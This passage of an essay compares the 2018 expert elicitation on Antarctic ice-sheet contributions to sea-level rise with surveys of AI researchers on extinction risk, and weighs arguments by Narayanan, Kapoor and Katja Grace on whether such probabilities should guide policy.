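Some recent research is less reassuring. Poinelli, Rignot and colleagues (2026), in *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model*, modelled seawater that pushes several kilometres under the grounded ice. Simulations that left this out were only a quarter as likely to reproduce the retreat seen since 1996. When it is included, Thwaites could come loose as early as 2038 from the underwater ridge that now holds it. Their estimate that Thwaites will add 30 mm to sea level by 2100 assumes no further warming, so it is closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

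Still, 30 mm is only about 3% of the 93 cm that the 2018 panel gave as West Antarctica's 95th percentile at 5 °C of warming. Losing all the ice in Thwaites would raise sea level by only 65 cm, so reaching 93 cm this century would require very large losses from neighbouring glaciers as well.

The outlook beyond 2100 is worse. The Potsdam Institute's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that today's warming may already have committed about 40% of West Antarctica's ice to eventual loss. This supports the experts' concern about later centuries. Their 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2200 was 7.5 m at 5 °C of warming. The finding is little help in estimating how much of the ice will be lost before 2100.

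The 2018 tail for 2100 therefore looks too high, though nobody can say by how much. If the organisers had asked for two sets of ranges, one assuming that cliffs collapse as in the 2016 model and one assuming they don't, a planner could now give the first set less weight and keep the rest of the study. Modellers are still adding processes such as the seawater under Thwaites, so it also seems too strong to say that a rise above 1.5 m is ruled out.

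### "A 5% chance of extinction"

News reports about AI risk usually contain less information than the ice-sheet table. In January 2024 *New Scientist* ran a headline about a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction, based on ESPAI. A year earlier Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that half of the researchers in the 2022 round gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI. That was true only of the question about losing control of AI. The median for the question about AI advances in general was 5%.

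AI Impacts notes that the survey's 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. In the FAQ on the survey's methods, Katja Grace writes that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate individually, though this doesn't show whether their combined estimate is accurate. She advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

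Journalists could borrow the IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence. They might write that the median AI researcher gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, that about two-fifths of respondents gave less than 5% and nearly as many gave at least 10%, and that confidence in all these figures is low.

Official assessments, by contrast, have described expert opinion in words. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its first full edition, in January 2025, adopted no probability of its own for the risk that people lose control of AI. It reported that some experts find the scenario implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. The second edition, in February 2026, also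 describes divided opinion in words.

This avoids false precision, but a reader can't tell whether "implausible" means one in a hundred or one in a million. A p-box would be more informative. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a p-box is an interval. The final medians of the sceptics and the worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would give an interval from 0.12% to 20%. An assessment could print both ends and explain that no accepted method narrows the gap. It should add that the organisers had picked people who disagreed.

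### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Publishing the numbers at all might make them seem more reliable than they are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but there is no comparable record or theory for AI catastrophes. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can accept before it restricts what they do, and that someone's guess is not such a reason.

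The same argument applies less strongly to the ice sheets, because the glaciologists had equations, measurements and a test to support their judgement. The IPCC still had low confidence in the result and declined to assign it a likelihood. By that standard, an untested survey about extinction deserves much less confidence.

In 2014, Granger Morgan, who ran one of the first climate elicitations, described when the method makes sense. It requires experts who know enough to make informed predictions. The organisers should build on the best available research, and turn to elicitation only if that research won't be enough by the time someone has to decide. They also need to develop and test their questions carefully, so that experts consider all the relevant evidence. Morgan warned against automatically combining the judgments of experts who have different models of how the world works, since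 it may be more useful to see whether their disagreement changes the decision.

The 2018 ice-sheet elicitation meets most of these conditions, although it pooled people who probably disagreed about ice cliffs. AI surveys meet the condition about timing, because governments are making decisions now. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends formal elicitation as one of the few options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. It is much more doubtful that anyone has predictive knowledge of an AI catastrophe as a whole, and not just of its measurable parts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that experts might observe directly, which excludes extinction. It also found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method, so even careful organisers must partly guess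 which methods to use.

One of Grace's two replies to the charge that AI researchers have no valid basis for such forecasts is that surveys can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The researchers don't need to be good forecasters for this purpose. Even if everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the respondents who put it at 5% or more would still be about 9% of everyone contacted. This refutes the claim whatever the true risk is, but it doesn't show that the worried researchers are right.

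Her other reply is that every policy is already a bet on some guess about the future. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the annual chance of a catastrophe is above 1%:

1% × 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if it refuses to name a probability. Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

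She is right that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the bet. But the calculation produces a threshold, not an estimate, and a government may have other reasons to reject a rule, such as the freedoms it would restrict. AI researchers' guesses about catastrophe are plausibly better than a minister's, but no one has shown that they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Thresholds help identify these policies. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the risk by 2100 is above 0.1%, both the sceptics at 0.12% and the worried specialists at 20% should support it, without having to settle who is right. If the threshold is 5%, the decision depends on which group to believe, and averaging their answers won't show which is right.
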